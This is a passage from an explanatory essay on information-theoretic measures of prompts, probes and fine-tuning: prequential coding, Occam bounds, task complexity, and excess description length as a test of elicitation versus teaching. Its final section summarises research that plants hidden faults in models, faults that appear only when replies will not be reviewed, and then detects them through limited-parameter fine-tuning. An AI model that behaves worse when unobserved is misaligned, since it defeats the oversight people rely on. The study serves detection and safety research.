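The sum has no upper limit on i, so it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the strings have a surplus of about 90 bits, and the noisy label has an infinite surplus because it never reaches the target. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the strings have a surplus of about 50 bits and the noisy label has none. The ranking now depends on the tolerance rather than on how many labels happened to be available. The tolerance is still a choice, but a researcher can defend it as a definition of success.

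### Recent uses

Researchers still use both control tasks and prequential coding. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used prequential coding to study whether a model took its answer from the text it was given or from memory, which is close to asking how much the prompt contributed. To make the source identifiable, they used passages that conflicted with the model's memory. For example, a model that would answer from memory that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport is given a passage that puts them in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", the answer came from the passage.

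They then tested four methods that score how much each word of the input influenced the answer. For each method, they trained a probe to predict the source of the answer from the five highest scores in the passage, and reported the average code length per answer. They also measured mutual information, which showed similar trends, but considered it prone to overfitting because it doesn't penalise complexity. In the tests with one conflicting passage, the best method typically removed only about 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the source, and two widely used methods removed about 9 per cent. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the passage or the model supplied an answer, even in cases built to make the difference clear.

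Some control tasks are now designed to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict when copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between sequences. Its control probes did no better than guessing, while nearly all its real probes were close to perfect. Both studies compare accuracy or a similar score instead of code length, so they show that a probe has found something real but not how many bits the probe needed to learn it.

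### Does a hint shorten the labels?

Perez and colleagues used prequential coding to study datasets instead of models. To test whether a capability helps with a task, they added its output to each input and measured whether the labels took fewer bits to encode. They first checked this method on questions about pictures, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. As expected, the labels took fewer bits when they added the numbers of cubes and spheres.

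Perez and colleagues then turned to HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require two pieces of information, such as whether Coldplay and the singer Pierre Bouvier are from the same country. Earlier studies disagreed about whether it helps to break these questions into parts. Perez and colleagues marked the paragraphs that answered each part, and this shortened the code, especially for a model trained from scratch. For a model that had already learned from other text, the marks helped most after a moderate amount of training and less towards the end. This may explain the disagreement, because some earlier studies looked only at fully trained models. The result is a practical example of Whitney's point about dataset size.

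A third experiment comes closer to prompting. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For "A man and a woman are dancing in the crowd" and "A man and woman dance alone", the dataset includes the written explanation "Being in a crowd means not alone." Such explanations shortened the code, and marking the important words in the sentences shortened it more. But the annotators knew the right label when they wrote the explanations, and this one nearly states that the sentences contradict each other. The method doesn't count the bits in the added text, so an explanation that simply stated the label would shrink the code to almost nothing and appear extremely helpful.

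Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to separate explanations that add something from those that only restate the answer. They compare each explanation with a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", this sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to predict the answer y from the restatement b alone, and another to predict it from the restatement and the explanation r together. The score is

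log₂ P(y | r, b) − log₂ P(y | b).

If the first model gives the answer a probability of one quarter and the second gives it one half, the explanation adds 1 bit. The score is negative if the explanation points to a different answer. An explanation of a wrong answer can get a positive score if it gives new reasons for that answer, so the score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

On a set of common-sense questions, two older measures based on accuracy gave high scores to the bare restatements, while REV gave them low ones. The older measures depend only on whether the added text helps a model find the answer, and a restatement helps because it contains the answer. All three measures ranked explanations written by people highest.

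REV's weakness is that the restatement already contains the answer. A perfect reader could extract it every time, so no explanation could add anything. Scores can be positive only because the trained models extract the answer imperfectly. For the task of comparing two sentences, Chen and colleagues even paraphrased the restatements to keep the models from learning to recognise the pattern. The score therefore measures information usable by one particular reader, and with a better reader, good explanations would score lower too.

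### From probes to prompts

Prompts are like probes up to a point, with answers in place of labels. In both cases, someone adds a component to a finished model, gets correct output and wants to know how much of it the component supplied. To run a random-label test on a prompt, a researcher would check whether the same method can find prompts that produce arbitrary answers. Bhargava and colleagues in effect did this when they searched for short prompts that could force even unlikely next words.

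*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a trained prompt, which reached about 94 per cent accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 74 per cent on random ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this made the prompt less selective than the other probes in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if it can tell the words apart, and some representations make that easier than others.

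The comparison fails when a person writes the prompt. In the prequential code, the probe is trained only on labels that Alice has already sent, and the bits used to send them have been counted. The writer of a prompt may know the answer and put it in directly, so a tester also has to count the bits in the prompt.

Another difference is that Voita and Titov had 950,000 tags, enough to see how quickly the probe learned, while a prompt written for one question has only one answer. If that answer is one of four options, the first block of the prequential code is also the only one, and it takes 2 bits no matter how well the model can predict the answer.

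## What changes when one prompt serves a whole task?

A prompt written for a single four-option question can easily hold the 2-bit answer. But testers usually use the same prompt for a whole set of questions, which *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls standard practice. A twenty-token prompt carries at most 340 bits no matter how many questions follow it, so the share of the answers it can hold shrinks as the set grows.

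To extend the two-part code to a whole task, the tester adds up the surprisals of all the correct answers, with and without the prompt, and counts the prompt's length once. If the prompt lowers the total surprisal by more than its own length, the difference came from the model, as with a single answer.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and without the prompt the model can only guess. Each answer then takes 2 bits, for a total of 2,000. With a 340-bit prompt, the average falls to 0.6 bits per answer, for a total of 600. The prompt and answers together take 940 bits, which is 1,060 fewer than the answers take without the prompt. The prompt reduces the bits needed for the answers by 1,400, but it could have supplied at most 340 of those bits itself.

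An average of 0.6 bits corresponds to roughly 90 per cent accuracy, provided the model's confidence is realistic. If the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others, a right answer takes 0.15 bits and a wrong one 4.9, so the average at 90 per cent accuracy is 0.63. Overconfidence raises the average, because a model that gives the correct option a probability of one in 1,000 needs 10 bits for that question alone.

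The prompt saves 1.4 bits per question, so after 243 questions the total saving exceeds the prompt's own 340 bits. This holds only if every question uses the same prompt. If each question had its own twenty-token hint, the hints together could carry 340,000 bits, and we could learn nothing from the comparison.

The measurement also depends on a fair baseline. Without instructions, a model may begin an essay instead of naming a letter, and the correct letter may then take 7 bits. Over 1,000 questions, the instruction "answer with one letter" could reduce the total from 7,000 bits to 2,000 even though the model is still guessing. To avoid this, the tester can use only the probabilities of the four letters, rescaled to add up to one. If the unprompted model already knows some of the answers and needs an average of only 1.2 bits per question, the baseline is 1,200 bits and the saving falls to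 260.

A counting argument shows that a prompt is very unlikely to save many bits by luck, however many prompts someone tries. Suppose coin tosses had decided the answer key. For each possible key, take the probability the model gives it after a prompt of L bits, multiply by 2^−L, and add up the results for all prompts. By the Kraft inequality, these sums total at most one over all 2²⁰⁰⁰ keys. A key on which some prompt saves k bits has a sum of at least 2^k × 2^−2000, so at most one key in 2^k allows such a saving. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for a saving of 1,060 bits, even if someone has tried every prompt.

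### When the prompt could hold the answer key

At 17 bits per token, a 400-token prompt can carry 6,800 bits, more than three times the length of the answer key. In principle, 118 tokens could hold the key. A real prompt would probably need more, because the model also has to match each answer to its question, but we can't conclude from the prompt's length alone that the answers came from the model.

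If the prompt is ordinary English, a code built for English shortens it to about 1,200 bits, at 3 bits per token. The prompt and answers then take 1,800 bits, only 200 fewer than guessing. A longer test would widen the gap more. With 10,000 questions at the same 0.6 bits each, even a 6,800-bit prompt gives a total of 12,800 bits, against 20,000 for guessing.

The other remedy is to test the prompt on new questions, where an answer key to the old ones is useless. If the tester fixes the prompt and then draws 1,000 new questions at random from the same source, the true error rate is at most 4 percentage points above the measured one, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for a prompt of any length, because the new questions had no influence on the prompt.

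Questions from the same source may still be too similar to the old ones. *TextReg* describes how automatic prompt search tends to produce longer prompts full of narrow instructions that suit particular examples. According to *TextReg* (2026), such a prompt can keep working on new questions from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different ones. Fresh questions also cannot exclude a prompt that explains a general method, since the method works on new questions too. (Whether the model learned that method from the prompt or already knew it is a separate problem, which researchers have mostly studied in fine-tuning.)

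### Prompt length and new questions

Fresh questions are not always available. Researchers reuse published tests for years, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) points out that a replacement test can easily differ from the original in systematic ways. For rare events, nobody can make a replacement. In these cases, the prompt's length gives a limit on how misleading its score can be.

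Suppose N questions come at random from some source, and someone then uses them to choose a prompt of L bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prompt's error rate on new questions exceeds its error rate on these N by at most

√[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N].

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) states it for any rule that predicts labels, measuring the rule's length by its Kolmogorov complexity.

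The proof starts with one prompt chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on the N questions is at least ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2Nε²). But the writer chooses the prompt after seeing the questions, so the guarantee must cover many candidates at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this requirement for learning in general. We therefore allow each prompt of L bits a failure probability of δ × 2^−L. By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ over all prompts. Setting e^(−2Nε²) equal to δ × 2^−L and solving for ε gives the formula.

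For 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.35 for a 340-bit prompt and 0.15 for a 60-bit prompt. These can be the same twenty-token English sentence, measured with a uniform code and with a code for English. The table shows both codes for prompts of 20 and 400 tokens, with the answers at 0.6 bits each:

| Prompt and code | Prompt length, bits | Prompt plus answers, bits | Saving over guessing, bits | Occam bound |
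|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, English code | 60 | 660 | 1,340 | 0.15 |
| 20 tokens, uniform code | 340 | 940 | 1,060 | 0.35 |
| 400 tokens, English code | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 | 0.65 |
| 400 tokens, uniform code | 6,800 | 7,400 | none | above 1 |

If the model gets 10 per cent of the 1,000 questions wrong, its error rate on new questions is at most 45 per cent with the 340-bit prompt and 25 per cent with the 60-bit one. Guessing would give an error rate of 75 per cent, so both prompts must do more than list answers. For the 400-token prompt, the bound is 75 per cent even with the English code, which is no better than guessing. A bound above 100 per cent gives no guarantee, because no error rate can be higher than that.

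The bound holds for every prompt at once, so it already allows for any amount of trial and error. The number of possible prompts doesn't matter either. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that a computer program that fits the data well and is short enough will generalise, however many other possible programs there are.

Yu and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and that no general guarantee can do better. They show the second part by constructing a model and a source of questions for which a long enough prompt can fit the sample and fail almost everywhere else. With 1,000 questions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, by their theorem, about 366 tokens are enough for a gap of at least 90 percentage points, which is close to the 400-token example. A real model may be much worse than the constructed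 one at reading an answer key, so a prompt of this length may still generalise well, but its length doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Fixing the code in advance

The proof requires the code to be fixed before the questions are drawn, because the code determines how much failure probability each prompt gets. Choosing the code after seeing the questions can make the bound meaningless. Suppose a prompt contains the whole answer key, and its writer then adopts a code in which the single digit 0 stands for that prompt. The prompt is now one bit long, and the formula gives a gap of only 0.04, although the prompt is useless on new questions.

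To apply this condition, Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything in the field when the test was created, fell asleep then, and has just woken up. The length of a method is the number of bits this referee needs to reproduce it. An instruction to train "with momentum 0.9" can be brief because that technique is older than the test. The referee needs a full explanation of batch normalisation, which came later and may have become popular because it did well on such tests.

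They applied this to ResNet-152, an image classifier with an error rate of 4.49 per cent on 50,000 test images. Its description took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew an earlier classifier, AlexNet. A version of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare gave upper limits of 7.39 to 9.49 per cent on the true error rate. The descriptions are short because they contain the training recipe, not the trained weights. The referee can use the recipe to retrain the classifier on the public training images.

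For a prompt, the sleeping referee can be a language model that has never seen the test, and its probabilities supply the code used to measure the prompt's length. If the model has read the test, it might give a high probability to a prompt that lists the answers, making the measured length misleadingly small. The model that answers the questions must not have seen them either, because the proof assumes that each prompt's effect on that model was fixed before the questions were drawn.

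### Language models as the code

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a language model as the code in this way. They wanted to explain why prompts adjusted for a long time on one set of examples still do nearly as well on new ones. Their prompts were for CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. To classify pictures, one writes a short text for each class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text best matches the picture.

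They built some of the prompts by an automatic search that added one token at a time, choosing whichever token most improved accuracy on the labelled pictures. Others were prompts that people had written. They measured the length of each prompt by its surprisal under the language model LLaMA-7B, and put this into a bound almost identical to Occam's. The table gives error rates and bounds in per cent:

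| Pictures and prompts | Error, pictures used | Error, new pictures | Bound, uniform code | Bound, language-model code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes, searched | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, searched | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, handwritten | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |

The ImageNet bound is close to the measured error because it is calculated over so many pictures. If the calculation used all of the roughly 1.2 million training pictures, the bound implies about 20,000 bits for the 1,000 class prompts. That is 20 bits per prompt, compared with about 145 under the uniform code. Spread over the pictures, the total is less than 0.02 bits each, while naming one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

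Akinwande and colleagues also tried random labels, as Hewitt and Liang had with probes. As they randomized more of the CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell on the training images as well as on new ones. The search, limited to five tokens per class, could not find prompts that fitted the false labels. This is direct evidence that the prompts could hold little information about the labels of individual images.

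With only 20 pictures per class, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 63.4 per cent, although the measured error was 13.8 per cent. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's vectors had a much lower error, 3.8 per cent, but its bound was above 100 per cent, so it guaranteed nothing. The lack of a guarantee is therefore not evidence that a method has memorised its examples.

The guarantees also assume that CLIP was not trained on the same pictures, which nobody outside its developer could check because the training data were not public. Even if the assumption holds, the bounds don't explain why CLIP can recognise dogs in the first place, because the analysis starts with a model for which good short prompts exist. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this.

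People often have only a few hundred examples when they write a prompt, too few for these bounds to work well. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, therefore shortened the code further by giving the language model a description of the task first. They used 150 to 300 online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. The description "We are trying to find classification labels for hate speech detection" makes a prompt about hate speech much less surprising to the model, which shortened the code for "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 57 bits to 39.

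Madras and colleagues searched for prompts with a low upper bound on the error rate and found "Is this hate speech?", which took 25 bits. Its bound was 46.8 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and its measured error on new comments was 11.2 per cent. When they searched for accuracy alone, they found a much longer prompt of about 120 bits, with a bound above 100 per cent. It made fewer errors than the short prompt on the comments used in the search (8.7 against 13.1 per cent) but more on new ones (14.1 against 11.2 per cent). The difference on new comments could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. They accept that even the best bound is still too loose to be useful by itself.

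They also tried a description that a search had adapted to successful prompts from an earlier run. This is legitimate only if the earlier run used different comments from those in the bound. Otherwise the description could bring uncounted information about the answers into the code.

### The shortest program for a task

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with fine-tuning, another way to adapt a model, by measuring the length of the complete program each requires. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Later training would mainly teach it which style of answer to give. Supporters had cited as evidence that models can be adapted with few examples, few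 changed weights or a prompt alone, but it was unclear how to compare these results.

A task T, in their definition, consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min {length of P : score of P ≥ δ}.

The conditional version, C(T_δ | θ), lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that many tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it.

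Unlike the two-part code, this measure does not count the bits needed to correct wrong answers. It sets a target score instead, so a program that reaches 70 per cent and one that reaches 90 per cent have to be compared on a curve of length against score. An answer key does not help with a task that has unlimited inputs. In practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the score on a finite test set and build their programs from separate training examples.

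They constructed three kinds of program:

- Some contain training examples. The program uses the model to decompress a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and moves on to the next batch. Arithmetic coding with the model keeps the examples short.
- Others contain new weights. These programs add a small set of trained weights to the model, at 16 bits per weight, or at a lower precision that the training itself chooses.
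- The rest contain a prompt, made up of a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, again compressed with the model.

The length includes the Python script that runs everything. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, translating English to French, and following instructions that a program can check, such as "do not use commas".

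After pre-training alone, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2 per cent. The script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest programs did, the prompt had only 654 bits. At 7 bits per answer, that is enough for 93 of the more than 1,000 test answers. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations.

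Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and added weights among the longest. With a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of an ordinary photo file, the largest model scored 78.4 per cent in mathematics, and much longer programs did little better.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. No program they tried got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 above 1.1 per cent in mathematics when its weights were random. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6 per cent and was about 5 million bits long, or 625 kilobytes. For following instructions, the best score required a program of about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3 needed a program of 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best mathematics score.

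Post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, greatly reduced these lengths. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) gave hardly any further improvement, though the paper's conclusion puts the figure at less than a kilobyte. Scores also rose, with SmolLM3's best result in mathematics going from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent.

All these lengths are upper bounds, like the results of a search for the shortest prompt, and task complexity is as uncomputable as Kolmogorov complexity. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard even when its length is limited, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Low figures are therefore much stronger evidence than high ones. The 4,358-bit program shows that a few hundred bytes are enough for 72.2 per cent, but SmolLM3 may have needed far less than the 6.2 gigabytes given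 for it.

That figure is almost certainly far too high. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so the program is about the size of a complete new copy of SmolLM3. The weights came from fine-tuning on the mathematics examples, which take only about 30 million bits when compressed. A program that contained the examples and repeated the training with the same random seed could in principle produce the same weights with less than a thousandth of the bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar comparison in discussing earlier work that compressed the effects of fine-tuning to one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight would still be 100 times the size of the dataset. The fall from gigabytes to a kilobyte therefore results partly from how they stored the longest programs, although a fall from 30 million bits to 10,000 would still be large.

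### What conditioning on a model leaves out

Post-training moved bits from the program into the model's weights, which the conditional measure does not count. A developer can always shorten a program this way, by first training the model on what the program would have contained. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of text. Both models' post-training data included examples based on the GSM8K training set and others in the style of the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this could partly explain the fall in program length.

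Including the weights would make the total much larger. An ordinary compressor shrinks SmolLM3's weights by about a fifth, from 48 billion bits to about 38 billion. Adding the program's length gives an upper bound on the task's complexity without a model, but nobody knows how much shorter a specialised mathematics program could be. The information the model contains about the task is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and with it, so that information remains unmeasured.

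The count also leaves out the Python libraries that the program calls and the work of finding the program. The researchers acknowledge that someone could make the program look shorter by moving part of it into a library, and say they did not do this. If the search examines 395,000 mathematics examples and keeps two for the prompt, only those two count towards the length. Running time isn't counted either, so for a program that trains the model for hours before answering, the count includes only its script and data.

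A low conditional complexity therefore shows that the information is in the model, but not what form it takes. If a model had memorised a test during training, a very short program could make it recite the answers, and the task would appear as simple as it does for a model that can work out the answers.

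## Can bits tell bringing out an ability from teaching it?

Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 80 per cent after its developer fine-tunes it on 100 solved examples. The examples may have given the model an ability it lacked, which is teaching, or brought out one it already had, which is elicitation. Prompts raise the same question, but fine-tuning stores the added information in the model's weights. *Bits That Count* (2026) explains that the distinction matters for safety because a model that already knows how to do something dangerous poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability. Someone with a few examples and little computing power might be able to bring out that knowledge.

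### A handful of parameters

One way to find out is to limit how much fine-tuning can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 per cent of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent took thousands to tens of thousands. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of parameters grew. This held across several task formats, subjects, and model families and sizes, including models that reason before answering.

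The study gives its bounds in parameters, but they are easy to convert into bits. At 16 bits each, 10 parameters can hold at most 160 bits and 100 can hold at most 1,600. Their positions add nothing if a random seed fixed in advance selects them. The 95 per cent result is weaker evidence of elicitation, because 10,000 parameters can hold 160,000 bits, enough for the answers to 80,000 four-option questions.

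The 100 parameters may hold much less than 1,600 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would be 200 bits for 100 parameters. But they studied facts such as the capital of the United States, not tiny changes to a finished model, so 1,600 bits is the safer limit.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuned a model by training 13 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 208 bits, less than a twenty-token prompt can carry. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's weight matrices unchanged and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable matrices. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA adds about 3 million trainable weights to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In their version, TinyLoRA, the change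 to a weight matrix W is

UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a factorisation of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share.

Reinforcement learning on the GSM8K school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 95 per cent with 120. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with the right final answer more likely. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, which as plain text would be 26 characters, far too short to explain how to solve word problems.

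The size of the gain is less certain. Another comparison in the same paper uses a starting accuracy of 88.2 per cent for the same model, taken from earlier work, and the 13 numbers raise it only to 91.8. Much of the 15-point gain may reflect details of the test, such as the prompt or the format the grader expects. The results on harder problems are more convincing. The 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter, which raised it to 55.2.

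Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They tested only mathematics. They found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. A small update could therefore reflect a general ability the model already had, familiarity with this kind of test, or both.

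When 13 numbers were trained on written solutions instead of rewards, accuracy reached only 83 per cent. Matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large. The paper's explanation is that training on a written solution makes the model fit every word, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. If so, the same ability in the same model needs about 200 bits when trained with rewards and 20,000 or more when trained on written solutions.

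### Excess description length

The number of parameters limits what an update can hold. To estimate how much a model actually took from its examples, Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length (EDL). For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*).

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the surprisal of the label yᵢ under the model just before it trains on example i, so the sum is the prequential code length of the labels. The final model is θ*, and L(θ*) is its average surprisal on the labels of new examples.

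In the story of Alice and Bob, the two now begin with identical copies of a pre-trained language model. Once Alice has sent all the labels by prequential coding, Bob has the fine-tuned model as well. He would still need n × L(θ*) bits for the labels of n new examples. The EDL is the rest of what Alice sent, the part that the model turned into better predictions. (Unlike surplus description length, the EDL needs no target level of surprisal, because it uses the level the model actually reached.)

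Suppose two models can only guess at four-option questions, at 2 bits per answer, and fine-tuning brings both down to 0.4 bits. One already has the ability, and its surprisal falls evenly to 0.4 over the first ten examples. Those ten labels take 12 bits and ten new ones would take 4, so the EDL is 8 bits. The other model lacks the ability. It makes no progress for 100 examples and then improves evenly over the next 900. Its first 1,000 labels take 200 + 1,080 = 1,280 bits and 1,000 new ones would take 400, so its EDL is 880 bits. The table shows what happens with different numbers of training examples:

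| Training examples | EDL, ability present | Per example | EDL, ability absent | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 | 880 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.0008 | 880 | 0.088 |

With 1,000 training examples, both models improve by the same 1.6 bits per question, so testing them before and after training would not distinguish them. Their EDLs differ by a factor of 110 because EDL adds up how far a model was from its final level during training. EDL per example falls from the start when the ability is present, but rises before it falls when the ability is absent.

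### What raises and lowers the count

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what affects the EDL. Suppose a coin toss decides every label, in training and in the test. Each training label takes one bit when the model first meets it, and each new label still takes one bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero however long the training lasted. (Hewitt and Liang's random tags were different, because a probe could use the tags it had memorised on new sentences.)

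The coin-toss result holds only if training stops before the model becomes overconfident. After memorising 1,000 tosses, an overconfident model may need 1.5 bits to encode each new one, so its EDL would be 1,000 − (1,000 × 1.5) = −500 bits.

A theorem in the same paper shows that the expected EDL is at least zero if the training and test examples come independently from the same source and no training step raises the expected surprisal on new examples. The result depends almost entirely on the second condition, because it means that the final model is on average no worse than any earlier one. That condition can fail if the learning rate is too high or if training continues after the model has started to memorise. Even when both conditions hold, a single measurement may be slightly negative by chance.

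A single label can sometimes supply many bits about a rule. Suppose a model gives equal weight to 1,024 possible rules, and only one of them gives the label "yes" for a certain example. If the label is "yes", it rules out the other 1,023 rules and so supplies 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain this by saying that the mutual information between a label and a rule can exceed the label's entropy. That is wrong, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. The label supplies 10 bits because the model had given "yes" a probability of only 1/1,024. On average, the label for this example supplies only about 0.01 bits, because it would nearly always be "no".

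The point about elicitation does not depend on the mistaken claim. Suppose a model can answer equally well in English or French and has no indication of which the tester wants. One example supplies the 1 bit needed to identify the language, and this removes the same bit of uncertainty from every later question where it would otherwise have remained. A few bits can therefore produce a large improvement across a whole task if they select something the model can already do.

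Rare abilities have little effect on the count. A rule that lowers surprisal by Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average by only π × Δ. If fine-tuning gives a model a new skill that lowers surprisal by 10 bits on one question in 100, the average falls by 0.1 bits. In 1,000 training examples, the skill comes up about ten times and adds at most about 100 bits to the EDL, so the total may be low even when the model has gained an important new ability.

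Learning the format of an answer can add to the count even if the model gains no ability. If the model has to begin every reply with "The answer is", those words are surprising at first and predictable after a few examples. The EDL per example may then fall early in training, as it does in elicitation, even if the model lacks the ability and learns it later. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

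They also consider a task made up of K separate facts. Each example involves one fact at random, and the model knows a fact once it has seen it. If an unknown fact takes Δ more bits than a known one, the expected EDL after n examples is about

KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

The total grows slowly at first, because the model knows only a few facts and those are unlikely to come up in the test. It levels off at KΔ. With 1,000 facts, the EDL per example peaks at about 1,790 examples, when the model has seen 83 per cent of the facts. Seeing all of them would take about 7,500 examples on average.

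### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

In *Bits That Count*, Donoway and colleagues test these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The results matched the two patterns in the table. As the dataset grew, the EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. Elicitation took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

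With a single example, the EDL cannot exceed the surprisal of that example's label, so it will be low whatever the model learned. The evidence for elicitation is that performance improved so much after so few bits. This evidence would be weaker if someone had tried many examples and reported only the best, because picking one example out of 1,000 can itself supply about 10 bits.

In the most direct test, the researchers trained a model on multiplication written with the usual operator, then measured the EDL on a target task that required this skill. The task showed the teaching pattern without the earlier training and the elicitation pattern with it, and the earlier training reduced the amount of information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had trained the skill in themselves, they knew which pattern to expect. In a separate check, they shuffled the labels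 at random and the EDL fell nearly to zero.

Donoway and colleagues also divided the EDL by the number of trainable parameters, to predict when training a small set of added weights would do worse than full fine-tuning. In elicitation, performance began to worsen at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, but in teaching it did so only above 1 bit. If each parameter had a fixed storage capacity, these thresholds should be the same. They leave open why the thresholds differ.

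### Abilities and tendencies

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to things a model can do but rarely does. They fine-tune the model on plain examples of an unwanted behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and update only a random fraction of the trainable weights. Another language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in replies to new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, they divide this score by the score after training all the weights.

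The researchers began with five models they had built from Qwen3-8B. Each had a hidden fault, such as endorsing bad arguments or ignoring obvious dangers, which appeared only when the background instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each was paired with a control model that behaved well under the same instructions. Ten types of prompt designed to expose the faults produced them equally often in the faulty models and the controls. But after training limited to 5 per cent of the weights, each faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its control did. In another test, the researchers trained every faulty model on all five faults. Four of the five models recovered their own fault almost completely but picked up the other four faults much less.

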